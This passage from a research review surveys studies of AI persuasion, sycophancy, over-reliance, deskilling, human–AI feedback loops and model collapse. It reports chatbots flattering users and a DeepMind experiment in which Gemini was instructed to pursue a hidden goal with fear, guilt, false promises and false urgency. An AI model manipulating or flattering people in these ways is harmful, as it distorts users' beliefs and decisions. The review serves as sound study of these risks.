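The largest experiments measure persuasion by asking people how far they agree with a statement, from 0 to 100, and comparing them with a control group. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*), 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 language models, which argued for set positions on 707 political issues. The conversations averaged nine minutes. In the average condition, participants ended up 9.4 points closer to the model's position than people who had no persuasive conversation.

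The researchers also told some models to concentrate on facts and evidence. These models moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. It found the same for interactive messages, but in Hackenburg and colleagues' much larger experiments, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message. Personalization therefore seems to add little to political persuasion, although it may matter more in other settings.

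Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. Across all the experiments, 81% of the models' claims were rated accurate. But one version of GPT-4o made accurate claims only 62% of the time when its instructions emphasized information, compared with 78% under other instructions. The falsehoods themselves don't seem to have persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors look more like a by-product of making so many claims.

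*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in experiments covering 18,978 conversations. The humans included 56 elite debaters, who helped choose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters shifted people's views by 8.3 points, and AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. This advantage disappeared when the researchers limited a model to the debaters' pace, with messages of about 50 words and a delay of about 90 seconds before each. At that pace, the model made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 37 at full speed.

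Participants were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up. This complicates the distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion respects people because they can examine the evidence and reject it. Few people can examine 37 claims in 15 minutes, so the models' persuasion may not meet that standard, even though most of the information they offered was accurate.

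*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) studied real elections in the United States, Canada and Poland by randomly assigning people to talk with a model that supported one of the two leading candidates. The effects on candidate preference were larger than those usually found for video advertisements. However, Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the results may not carry over to ordinary politics.

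### How long the effects last

Both 2025 studies and the comparison with human experts included follow-ups. By then, the persuasive effects had faded considerably but not always disappeared.

| Experiment | Time since the conversation | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, UK political issues | One month | 36% to 42% of the effect |
| *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* | More than a month | About a third of the effect |
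| Hackenburg and colleagues, AI against human experts: attitudes | 5 to 10 months | AI: 1.9 of 12.9 points; humans: 0.4 of 7.3 points |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, AI against human experts: donations | About 4.5 months | No detectable effect on a new donation |

The 1.9-point effect is small but statistically distinguishable from zero, while the humans' 0.4-point effect is not. An effect that lasts for months is hard to explain as politeness toward the researchers, since few people would remember what answer they wanted. The donation result is less encouraging for persuaders. Right after the conversation, AI had raised about 15 pence more per person, out of a possible £1, than professional fundraisers had.

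### Changing minds and getting people to act

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether conversations with AI could get people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The participants were 14,779 UK adults. Conversations of about seven minutes raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

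The models and strategies that changed attitudes most were not the ones that gained the most signatures. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 conditions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second, neither distinguishable from zero. With so few conditions, the experiments could have missed a modest relationship. Still, the fact-heavy strategy was among the best of the eight for changing attitudes and the worst for signatures, though it raised signing by 16.2 points.

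Attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while signing rose mostly among those who already supported it. An experiment that measures only opinions could therefore miss the effect of a campaign that gets existing supporters to act.

### Whether manipulative tactics work

Counting how many people changed their minds cannot show how much of the change came from manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, measured process and outcome separately. Its 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds, or a choice between two nutritional supplements.

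About a third of the participants read cards that favored one option. The rest talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of promoting one option. In one condition, it was instructed to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. In the other, it had the same goal but was not instructed to manipulate, and it was told not to deceive anyone.

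A second language model then looked for eight manipulative tactics in the conversations about public policy. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when Gemini had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it did not. But there was often no significant difference in how far people changed their views or behavior:

- **Public policy:** Both versions influenced people more than the cards on most measures, with no significant difference between the two.
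- **Finance:** The manipulative version was better at strengthening views that people already held. It was not significantly better at reversing views or persuading people to stake money.
- **Health:** The manipulative version reversed more views than the other version or the cards. Without instructions to manipulate, the model strengthened existing views less often than the cards did.

Some tactics may backfire. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less movement toward the model's position, while disparaging other groups was associated with more. These are only correlations, and a model might appeal to guilt when someone is already resisting.

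El-Sayed and colleagues argued that preventing process harm would also prevent many bad outcomes. The DeepMind results give that argument only mixed support. They show that counting manipulative replies is a poor way to predict a model's influence. But they don't refute the argument, because the experiment measured whether people changed their minds or acted, and for ethical reasons it could not let them come to real harm. Results also differed between India and the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons, so Hackenburg and colleagues' UK figures may not hold elsewhere.

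### Sycophancy, or influence nobody intended

In all these experiments, someone chose what the model should argue for, whereas a sycophantic model leans toward whatever the user already thinks. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Alignment Without Understanding* that people who flatter usually want something, but a language model has no comparable motive. Some philosophers define manipulation as intentional, which would exclude sycophancy. El-Sayed and colleagues' definition could include it if the agreement exploits a bias and makes a person's decisions worse.

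The main fear is that sycophancy makes people more certain of views they already hold. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied people who told an AI about a past conflict with another person. After sycophantic replies, people were more convinced they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the AI more and were more likely to say they would use it again.

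In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested whether ordinary AI advice pushes people further in the direction they already favor. They gave 1,510 US adults ten tasks each from a set of 30, including dividing money with a stranger, choosing investments and calculating tax. Participants first said whether they were leaning toward a higher or lower answer. They then either decided immediately or first talked with a chatbot, which was either a typical one or one whose instructions made it more sycophantic.

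The typical chatbot was already sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. To measure its effect, the researchers compared people who had started on opposite sides:

divergence = average choice of those leaning high − average choice of those leaning low

Without a chatbot, this gap was 1.03 standard deviations. Talking with the typical chatbot lowered the choices of people leaning high by 0.11 and raised those of people leaning low by 0.10, shrinking the gap by about 0.22 standard deviations, or roughly a fifth. The gap shrank by 0.13 when the researchers used ratings of certainty for the three tasks that had only two possible answers. Accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations in tasks with a correct answer. Of the 249 experts surveyed, 82% had predicted that AI advice would push people further apart.

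Conlon and Schwardmann think that people learned something from the advice and discounted the flattery. Choices converged more in conversations where the chatbot raised more opposing considerations or objective facts. They converged less among people who seldom used AI, who may not have learned to discount its agreement. Both patterns are correlations, so the explanation remains tentative.

Sycophancy still reduced the convergence. When 77% of the chatbot's considerations supported the user, people ended up almost as far apart as those who had received no advice. This is compatible with the results on personal conflict, because *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* compared a sycophantic AI with one designed to avoid sycophancy. That comparison shows that a more agreeable chatbot can be worse than a less agreeable one, but not whether people would have been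 better off with no chatbot, which Conlon and Schwardmann tested.

There is less evidence on political views than some citations suggest. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) write in *Position* that sycophantic tendencies amplify extreme views, citing a 2025 preprint by Rathje and colleagues among other work. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, that preprint found no effect of standard models on attitudes toward four polarized issues, although models deliberately made sycophantic or the opposite sometimes shifted them. Standard models may reinforce beliefs more in other settings. Conlon and Schwardmann cite *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), by Batista and Griffiths, as evidence that AI use may heighten confirmation bias when people try to discover a hidden rule.

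Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that sycophancy might do more harm where people's identities are at stake. Convergence is desirable in a tax calculation, but it may just be homogenization when people are deciding how much to give a stranger.

### From one conversation to an election

An average shift of nine points can occur without anyone changing sides, for example if everyone moves from 30 to 39 and remains opposed. In Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison of AI with human experts, 48% of people who had opposed a position supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human persuader. But these were positions on single policies, and voters can change their minds about a policy without changing their vote.

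The effect on an election would also depend on how many people had such conversations. If one voter in 50 did, a shift of 12.9 points among them would move the average for the whole electorate by about a quarter of a point, and the 1.9 points that remained months later would move it by about 0.04 points. Even one in 50 might be optimistic for a campaign, because the conversations that produced these effects typically lasted 14 minutes and the participants were paid.

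Voters in a real campaign would also hear from the other side, possibly through an equally persuasive chatbot, whereas the control groups in the UK experiments did not. But a few votes can decide a close election, and a campaign might gain more by getting its supporters to act than by changing anyone's mind. The petition results suggest that AI could help with that, although voting takes more effort than signing a petition.

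Single conversations are weak evidence of how a chatbot influences someone who consults it every day. Small effects might accumulate, or each might fade before the next. If a widely used model favored one side, it would also influence people in the same direction across millions of conversations, which is less likely with thousands of independent canvassers. Hackenburg and colleagues raise a related concern that AI companies could influence political contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

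Changes in public opinion are also a poor measure of harm. A shift may be for the better, and serious harm can occur without any overall shift. If two rival campaigns used equally persuasive chatbots that made many false claims, their effects on the polls might cancel out, but voters on both sides would hold more false beliefs.

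## Over-reliance and cognitive offloading

People can also adopt a chatbot's plausible but false answer without being persuaded, because they don't check it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) treats over-reliance as a behavior distinct from trust. Someone who doubts a system may still accept its output to save time.

### Measuring reliance

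*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. People over-rely when they accept incorrect advice and under-rely when they reject correct advice. The basic measure of over-reliance is

over-reliance rate = wrong advice accepted ÷ all wrong advice

Over-reliance, measured as the share of a model's errors that users accept, can rise even when users accept fewer errors in total. If a model gives advice in 1,000 cases and is wrong in 100 of them, and users accept 70 of the errors, the rate is 70%. If a better model makes only 20 errors and users accept 18, the rate rises to 90%. Users may have stopped checking, or the remaining errors may be harder to spot, and the rate alone is not enough to tell which.

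The total damage depends on how much each error costs. If each of the 70 errors cost $1,000 and each of the 18 cost $10,000, losses would rise from $70,000 to $180,000. Under-reliance can also do more damage than over-reliance. The better model is right 980 times, so users who wrongly overrule it in 2% of those cases make about 20 mistakes, slightly more than the 18 they make by accepting its errors.

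The rate of over-reliance and the damage it causes do not measure whether users could still do the work without the model. A taxonomy therefore needs to record the rate, the damage and any loss of skill separately. A broad category such as MIT's "overreliance and unsafe use" could cover all three, and if over-reliance were then reported to have "increased", readers could not easily tell which of them had risen.

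*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out a stricter measure, which counts only cases where the user first answered correctly and then switched to the AI's wrong answer. Suppose users of the weaker model were right at first in 60 of the 100 cases where it erred, and switched to the wrong answer in 30 of those 60. The stricter rate is 50%. The other 40 errors they accepted were in cases they would have got wrong anyway. This measure estimates the AI's effect more fairly, but researchers have to ask people for an answer before showing them the AI's, and few people use a chatbot that way.

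Published rates also use different denominators. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that teams answering questions with AI help missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from it, and that AI misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. Under-reliance was apparently the bigger problem. The 1.7% is a share of all the cases where the teams started out right, including those where the AI was also right, so it isn't comparable with the 70% above.

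### From single errors to dependence

Ibrahim and colleagues set out possible effects of over-reliance in two settings, for individuals and for larger groups:

| Setting | Short term | Long term |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare, individual | A doctor follows an incorrect AI diagnosis | Professionals' diagnostic skills decline |
| Healthcare, institution | A hospital adopts AI diagnosis without adequate ways to verify it | Departments reorganize around AI, with less human oversight |
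| Personal advice, individual | A user accepts flattering or biased advice uncritically | A user's self-worth comes to depend on an AI companion's approval |
| Personal advice, society | Communities adopt similar advice and make similar decisions | Social norms shift toward having AI validate personal choices |

Long-term effects do not have to result from short-term ones. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish over-reliance, a failure of judgment in a particular instance, from overdependence, a lasting habit of using a system in place of one's own judgment and learning. A doctor with a tool that was never wrong could not over-rely on it, but might still forget how to diagnose without it. Rates of over-reliance are also hard to calculate for personal advice, where there is often no correct answer.

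Incident counts also depend on whether over-reliance is treated as a harm or a cause. Li and colleagues counted it as a harm and recorded a single case. Ibrahim and colleagues treated it as a cause and used three language models to search 1,339 incidents for cases where people had relied on AI without adequate checking. They found that such incidents had become more numerous as AI spread and had made up a sustained share of the total over the past decade.

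In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) use the term "calibration debt" for a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance independent evidence would justify. In their account, each satisfactory answer encourages a little more reliance, and severe failures may be too rare to correct it. An organization might then discover the gap only in a case with serious consequences.

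Personal experience is a poor guide to an AI system's error rate. Suppose someone carefully checks 100 answers and finds no mistakes. A system that is wrong 3% of the time would produce such a run about once in 20 attempts (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048), so even this much checking can't confidently rule out an error rate of nearly 3%. Most users check far less, and they may count an answer as satisfactory just because nothing went visibly wrong.

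Kasneci and Kasneci illustrate calibration debt with a schematic graph, not measurements. The term "debt" may also suggest consequences that never arrive, because more reliance is warranted once a company replaces a model with a more accurate one. An organization could measure its own calibration debt with a method from *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of research on people working with AI. The organization would plant known errors in the AI's output and count how many its reviewers catch.

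### Offloading beliefs

The harm is less obvious when people let an AI form their beliefs than when they accept a wrong diagnosis from it. Guingrich and colleagues set three conditions for belief offloading. The AI's output must be a real cause of the person adopting the belief (uptake), the person must reason or act on the belief (formation), and the belief must go on guiding them later (integration). In their example, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot where to buy groceries, and it suggests Waitrose, an upmarket chain. The newcomer keeps shopping there and gradually comes to identify with a "posh" group, although their own values would have led them to the cheaper ALDI.

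If the newcomer had asked for prices and distances and then decided, that would have been ordinary cognitive offloading. Asking a chatbot to collect arguments for and against a policy is similar, provided the person still decides what to believe. It becomes belief offloading when the person holds a view mainly because the AI endorsed it. That view may well be true, so belief offloading can happen without over-reliance as measured above.

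Much offloading is harmless, but Guingrich and colleagues propose a threshold of epistemic risk beyond which it becomes a concern. They argue that people reach it sooner when they offload beliefs than when they offload stored facts such as phone numbers, because beliefs guide actions and support other beliefs. For example, someone who lets a chatbot decide which news sources are reliable may accept many claims from those sources. Guingrich and colleagues rate the risk as low to moderate for shopping and high for politics and religion.

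The threshold is theoretical and has no units, so nobody can yet tell whether a particular user has crossed it. The conditions are also somewhat loose, since the formal definition requires all three but, according to the discussion, earlier stages may already qualify. Another objection is that people have always taken beliefs from others. Guingrich and colleagues answer that a chatbot generates or frames a claim instead of passing on one that somebody holds. This distinguishes chatbots from friends better than from newspapers, which also select and frame claims.

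### Dependence in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's study of conversations with its own chatbot, provides some evidence on how often people hand over their judgment. The researchers used language models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, looking for ones that could distort a user's view of reality, replace the user's value judgments, or lead the user to act against their own values. They call this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript seldom reveals what someone truly values or does next.

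One of Sharma and colleagues' hypothetical examples resembles the flooded consultation. Someone who wants to protect a forest is short of time and asks an AI to write their public comment, which then fails to express their position. They have lost no skill, since they could still have written a faithful comment themselves. Conversely, Sharma and colleagues don't count every lost skill as disempowering. People who can no longer navigate by the stars can still get where they want to go with GPS.

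Severe potential for distorting reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, making it the most common severe type. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean 76,000 such conversations daily. Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of use.

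The team also found signs that some of this potential had become real. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and some then ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. In 0.018%, users seemed to have acted against their values. Some had sent AI-drafted messages and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me", though every one of those messages could have passed a test of factual accuracy.

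Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably lower bounds, because many people never return to a chatbot to say they regret its advice. But false positives could make the estimates too high. If the classifier wrongly rated one conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076%. In validation, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but that standard is too loose to rule out an error rate that low.

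Both potential and actual disempowerment were more common in conversations where users showed signs of dependence on the AI, such as distress when it was unavailable. The same language model judged all of these from the same transcripts, which may have strengthened the association. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more approval than average. People in other experiments similarly preferred sycophantic replies. Rated conversations with this level of potential also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, although a change in who submitted ratings might explain the increase.

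### Taking the AI away

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested what people can do alone, which conversations can't show, in three randomized experiments with 1,222 people in the US. Some participants practiced with GPT-5, which was available in a sidebar and already had the solution to each problem, and others practiced without it. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three new problems. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

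| Experiment | People analyzed | Solved without AI (AI group / control) | Skipped (AI group / control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| 2: fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% (not significant) |
| 3: reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. It excluded people who solved fewer than three practice problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass by copying answers. As a result, the exclusions removed 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group. The second experiment screened people with a pretest before anyone had access to AI, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6.

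How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, the 61% of participants who said they mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints or clarification. The groups had similar pretest scores, but participants chose how to use the AI, and the pretest's three easy questions may not have revealed differences in motivation.

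The results also don't show that the AI group lost an ability, since the control group had just worked through the practice problems unaided and may have learned more. People's pay did not depend on accuracy, so they had little reason to persist and might try harder at work or in an exam. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested people immediately after 10 to 15 minutes of exposure and don't know whether the effect would last even a few hours.

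Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, proposes separating two quantities that such experiments can confuse:

transfer effect = later unaided score after AI practice − later unaided score after other practice

tool-removal cost = score with the tool now − score without it now

Anyone who stops using a good calculator will perform worse without it, even if their arithmetic is as good as ever. This drop is a tool-removal cost. Only the transfer effect measures how earlier use affected later ability, and Trattner would measure it after a delay and on new material. Liu and colleagues used new problems but no delay.

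Another randomized experiment, reported in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), found no harm. Participants diagnosed the root cause of a problem with or without AI, then answered questions about it unaided. Those who had used AI did no worse, and the less educated among them did slightly better. This is compatible with Liu and colleagues' results because the questions were about the problem participants had just worked on, and an AI explanation can help someone understand one problem without preparing them to solve another.

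The longer studies mostly concern students. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial, published by Bastani and colleagues in 2025, in which high-school students with unrestricted GPT-4 did 48% better than the control group in math practice but 17% worse in an exam without it. Students given a version designed to tutor them largely avoided the loss. Trattner also cites a study of 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months, which estimated that AI adoption raised homework scores and lowered closed-book exam scores. That study was not randomized, so its estimates depend on assumptions about how the students would have progressed without AI.

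### A disputed case of lost skill

*AI as Teammate* (2026), on medical training, uses "deskilling" only for the decline of a skill that someone already had, through sustained disuse. Under this definition, a student who never learns algebra has not been deskilled. The most discussed example of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Budzyń and colleagues found in 2025 that after clinics introduced AI to help detect adenomas, experienced doctors' detection rate in procedures without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

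*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* lists several reasons for doubt. The study covered only 19 doctors, and the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection. The researchers did not report how long doctors spent looking, and neither the number of adenomas per procedure nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) classes evidence from single studies or designs open to confounding as a "signal", which can suggest a hypothesis but not confirm it.

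A later Norwegian trial found no deskilling. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured how often a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Among experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after its removal. Among inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. The difference between their rates before and after AI was not significant once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

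The trial is too small to rule out a substantial loss. For experienced doctors, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio was 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end would correspond to a fall in detection rate from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the decline in the earlier study, although the two studies counted different growths. These doctors may also never have relied much on AI, since it had not improved their detection rate.

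Pedersen and colleagues suggest another explanation, that deskilling may be temporary. The 2025 study tested doctors without AI while they were still using it in other procedures, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If so, both results could be right, but for different situations. The 2025 result would matter more to a hospital worried about a sudden outage, because its doctors would have no time to readjust.

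### Whether the effects last

Research on earlier technologies gives some reason to doubt that AI will cause lasting cognitive decline. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites two meta-analyses, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. A third, covering 57 studies and more than 400,000 older adults, found that people who used more technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. This may be partly because healthier people find technology easier to use, but it does not fit a general theory of mental decline. People may lose some skills when they rely on a tool but use the time saved to practise others.

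Ibrahim and colleagues reply that calculators replace a narrow skill and almost never make mistakes, whereas language models can replace writing, critical reasoning and judgment together and are less reliable. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* adds that older tools took over storage and calculation but left people to compose their own thoughts. It treats this as a hypothesis with only early support. The argument about reliability weakens as models make fewer mistakes, but the argument about breadth does not.

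Aviation has been automated for longer. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) reports that, among 126 airline pilots, recent practice predicted performance on a manual approach better than total flying experience did. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reviews other research, which found that pilots in automated cockpits largely kept their manual skills but became worse at diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. Evidently, even experts' skills can fade, though the findings on practice suggest that regular unaided work might preserve them.

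None of this evidence shows how much a given reduction in practice weakens later performance, or how long retraining would take to restore it. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* identifies both as open questions and proposes linking work records to repeated tests without AI. Such tests would matter most where people use the skill they are losing to check the AI, since a doctor who gets worse at finding adenomas also gets worse at noticing the ones the software missed.

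## Feedback loops between people and AI systems

If a doctor misses the same growths as the software, and a hospital trains the next version on that doctor's reports, the next version will probably miss them too. In a feedback loop like this, an error changes the evidence people would need to correct it. Most experiments on persuasion and over-reliance test how people respond to a fixed system. Researchers who study feedback examine what happens over many rounds, when the people and the system both change.

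### Five loops in automated decisions

Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, sort loops by which part of a decision process the decision goes on to change. A loan application shows the steps of the process:

1. Someone from the wider population applies.
2. The applicant has some real ability to repay, which the lender cannot observe directly.
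3. The lender records features that stand in for this ability, such as a credit score.
4. A model trained on past cases predicts whether the applicant will repay, and a rule turns the prediction into a decision, such as lending to everyone above a threshold.
5. The borrower repays or defaults, and the lender may add the case to its training data.

The decision can affect later cases in five ways, each of which can change a particular kind of bias.

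| Loop | What the decision changes | Example | Bias it can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who uses or applies to the system | Voice assistants work badly for non-native speakers, who stop using them, so later training data contain fewer of their voices | Representation |
| Individual | People's real characteristics | Recommended news articles shift a reader's political opinions | Historical |
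| Feature | The measurements that stand in for those characteristics | A borrower repays a loan, and their credit score rises | Measurement |
| Model | The data used to train or test the model | A hiring system gets data on job performance only for people the company hired | Representation |
| Outcome | The result that the model was predicting | A lender charges a risky borrower more interest, which makes default more likely | Measurement |

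Representation bias means the data don't match the population. Measurement bias means the recorded features or outcomes are less accurate for some people than for others. Historical bias can exist even in accurate data, because the data describe a world shaped by earlier unfair treatment.

Knowing which feedback loop is causing a problem helps in choosing a remedy. If a lender doesn't know whether the people it rejects would have repaid, it could lend to a few of them and find out. That wouldn't help if high interest rates were causing the defaults, and a more accurate model would only predict those defaults better. People's responses to the system also complicate the choice. A student who studies harder to meet a college's published criteria changes their real ability, while one who only practices for the test changes just their score. Pagan and colleagues note that research papers often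 don't clearly distinguish the two.

They also simulated each loop on a platform that recommends one item to 1,000 users in two groups. In the sampling loop, users who got no recommendation left, and newcomers tended to belong to whichever group was larger. The less interested group shrank from 504 users to 89. In the individual loop, recommendations changed people's interests, and the two groups moved toward opposite extremes.

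In the feature loop, the platform initially underestimated one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and new click data gradually corrected this bias. The model loop also improved predictions for both groups, but much more slowly for the less interested one, because the platform rarely showed them the item and so collected little data on them.

These results depend heavily on the simulations' assumptions. In the individual loop, every recommendation was assumed to raise a user's interest and every missing one to lower it, which makes polarization almost inevitable. The simulations show what each loop can do, but not how often it does so on real platforms. They also show that a system can be stable but unfair, since the platform that lost most of one group remained stable afterward.

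Bias can also build up unnoticed if people check a system only once. Baumann (2025) points out in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* that many fairness audits examine a system's outputs at a single point in time. If a predictive policing system sends more patrols to a neighborhood, the police make more arrests there, and the arrests then seem to justify the patrols whatever the true crime rate. An audit early in this loop might find only a small disparity.

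### From decisions to generated text

A chatbot usually produces text rather than decisions about people, but its output can feed back into AI systems in similar ways. *AI Systematically Rewires the Flow of Ideas* (He, Qiu et al., 2025) describes AI as a producer, mediator and receiver of information. People learn from what models write, developers train models on what those people write next, and some of the training text comes directly from other models.

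When people learn from a model, the effect resembles the individual loop, and retraining resembles the model loop. But a hiring system only selects which real cases enter its training data, whereas a language model can write the data itself. A loop can also operate without retraining. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) studies groups of language models whose earlier choices accumulate as recommendations and influence later ones, while the models stay the same.

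*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports the most detailed experiments on how people and AI pass a bias back and forth, with 1,401 participants. In one task, 50 participants saw each set of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were sadder, but participants chose "more sad" for 53%. The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these answers, and it chose "more sad" for 65% of new sets.

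Another 50 people then judged each set, saw the network's answer and could change their own. Their initial answers also shifted toward "more sad", from 51% in the first block of trials to 61% in the last. They gave these answers before seeing the network's judgment of the same faces, so they had not simply copied it.

The network exaggerated the bias because the human answers were noisy. When the researchers trained it on correct answers with 3% switched to "more sad", its bias stayed at 3%. When they trained it on random answers, of which 53% were "more sad", it chose "more sad" every time. If the faces give no clue to the answer, the most accurate strategy is to always choose the more common one.

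No similar drift occurred when people learned from other people. Both the content of the advice and its label seemed to matter. The share of "more sad" answers reached only 55% when participants believed that the network's answers came from a person, and about the same when they saw human answers labeled as AI.

The same process can improve judgment. In a task about moving dots, people who worked with an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. A biased algorithm increased their bias about as much as the accurate one increased their accuracy, but they believed the biased one had influenced them less.

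Glickman and Sharot didn't retrain the network on the last group's answers, so the face experiment covers most of a loop but not a second round. It also suggests that AI can preserve mistakes that people would otherwise stop making. The first participants chose "more sad" for 57% of the sets in the first quarter of the task and for only 52% after that, but their early mistakes stayed in the training data.

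### Homogenization

Homogenization makes people's judgments more alike, whether or not they become less accurate, whereas a bias shifts them in one direction. Homogenization can't be detected from a single text. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of research papers on human-computer interaction, summarizes an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which ideas from a language model made individual stories better but more similar. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes a similar result for brainstorming. Each person using ChatGPT produced more ideas, but the group's ideas became more alike because the model suggested similar things to different users.

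According to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), writing tends to converge in style even when people use models from different companies, so switching to another company's chatbot may not help much. The way developers tune models may contribute to this convergence. In an experiment by Padmakumar and He, people wrote argumentative essays alone, with a basic language model, or with one tuned using human feedback. Essays written with the tuned model were less diverse.

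*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* also cites a 2024 study in which AI use raised researchers' output and citations three- to fivefold but narrowed the range of topics studied across science. Each researcher has a reason to use AI even if science as a whole would benefit from more variety. The loss of variety would be a societal harm even if no individual paper got worse.

Some homogenization is harmless or even welcome. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* also summarizes an analysis of 880,000 text records, in which AI made the writing more uniform but left the core content the same. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) found that AI rewriting weakened the traces of authors' native languages in research abstracts. The experiment used one model to rewrite every abstract, so its authors treat the result as an upper bound on the effect in practice. Many researchers would be glad to lose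 traces of their native language, especially if reviewers hold them against a paper. A taxonomy that put uniform grammar and a narrower range of scientific questions in the same category would hide the most important distinction, which is between harmless and harmful homogenization.

These studies also don't establish whether there is a feedback loop. If a thousand people ask one chatbot for a story idea, their stories may be similar only because they used the same source, and the similarity could disappear once they stopped using it. In a feedback loop, people would keep writing similar stories without the chatbot, or developers would train the next model on those stories, which would narrow its suggestions further.

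### Model collapse

Most research on the retraining part of the loop leaves people out. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines model collapse as a decline in generative models' performance as developers train successive generations on more and more AI-generated data.

Rare material is at particular risk. Suppose that one document in 1,000 mentions a local farming method, and a developer trains a model on 1,000 documents drawn at random. The chance that none of them mentions the method is 37% (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). If none does, and the next model is trained only on the first model's output, the method is probably lost permanently. Even if it survives the first round, it could disappear in any later one.

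*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves a version of this for data that follow a normal distribution, when each generation's output completely replaces the data before it. The expected distance between the model's distribution and the real one, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap, is at least

1 − exp(−T²d ÷ 128πn)

Here T is the number of generations, d the effective dimension of the data and n the smallest sample used. With d = 10 and n = 1,000, this minimum is about 0.002 after ten generations and 0.22 after 100. Larger samples delay the collapse but don't prevent it. Including real data changes the result, and the proof's author argues that even 1% real data makes a qualitative difference.

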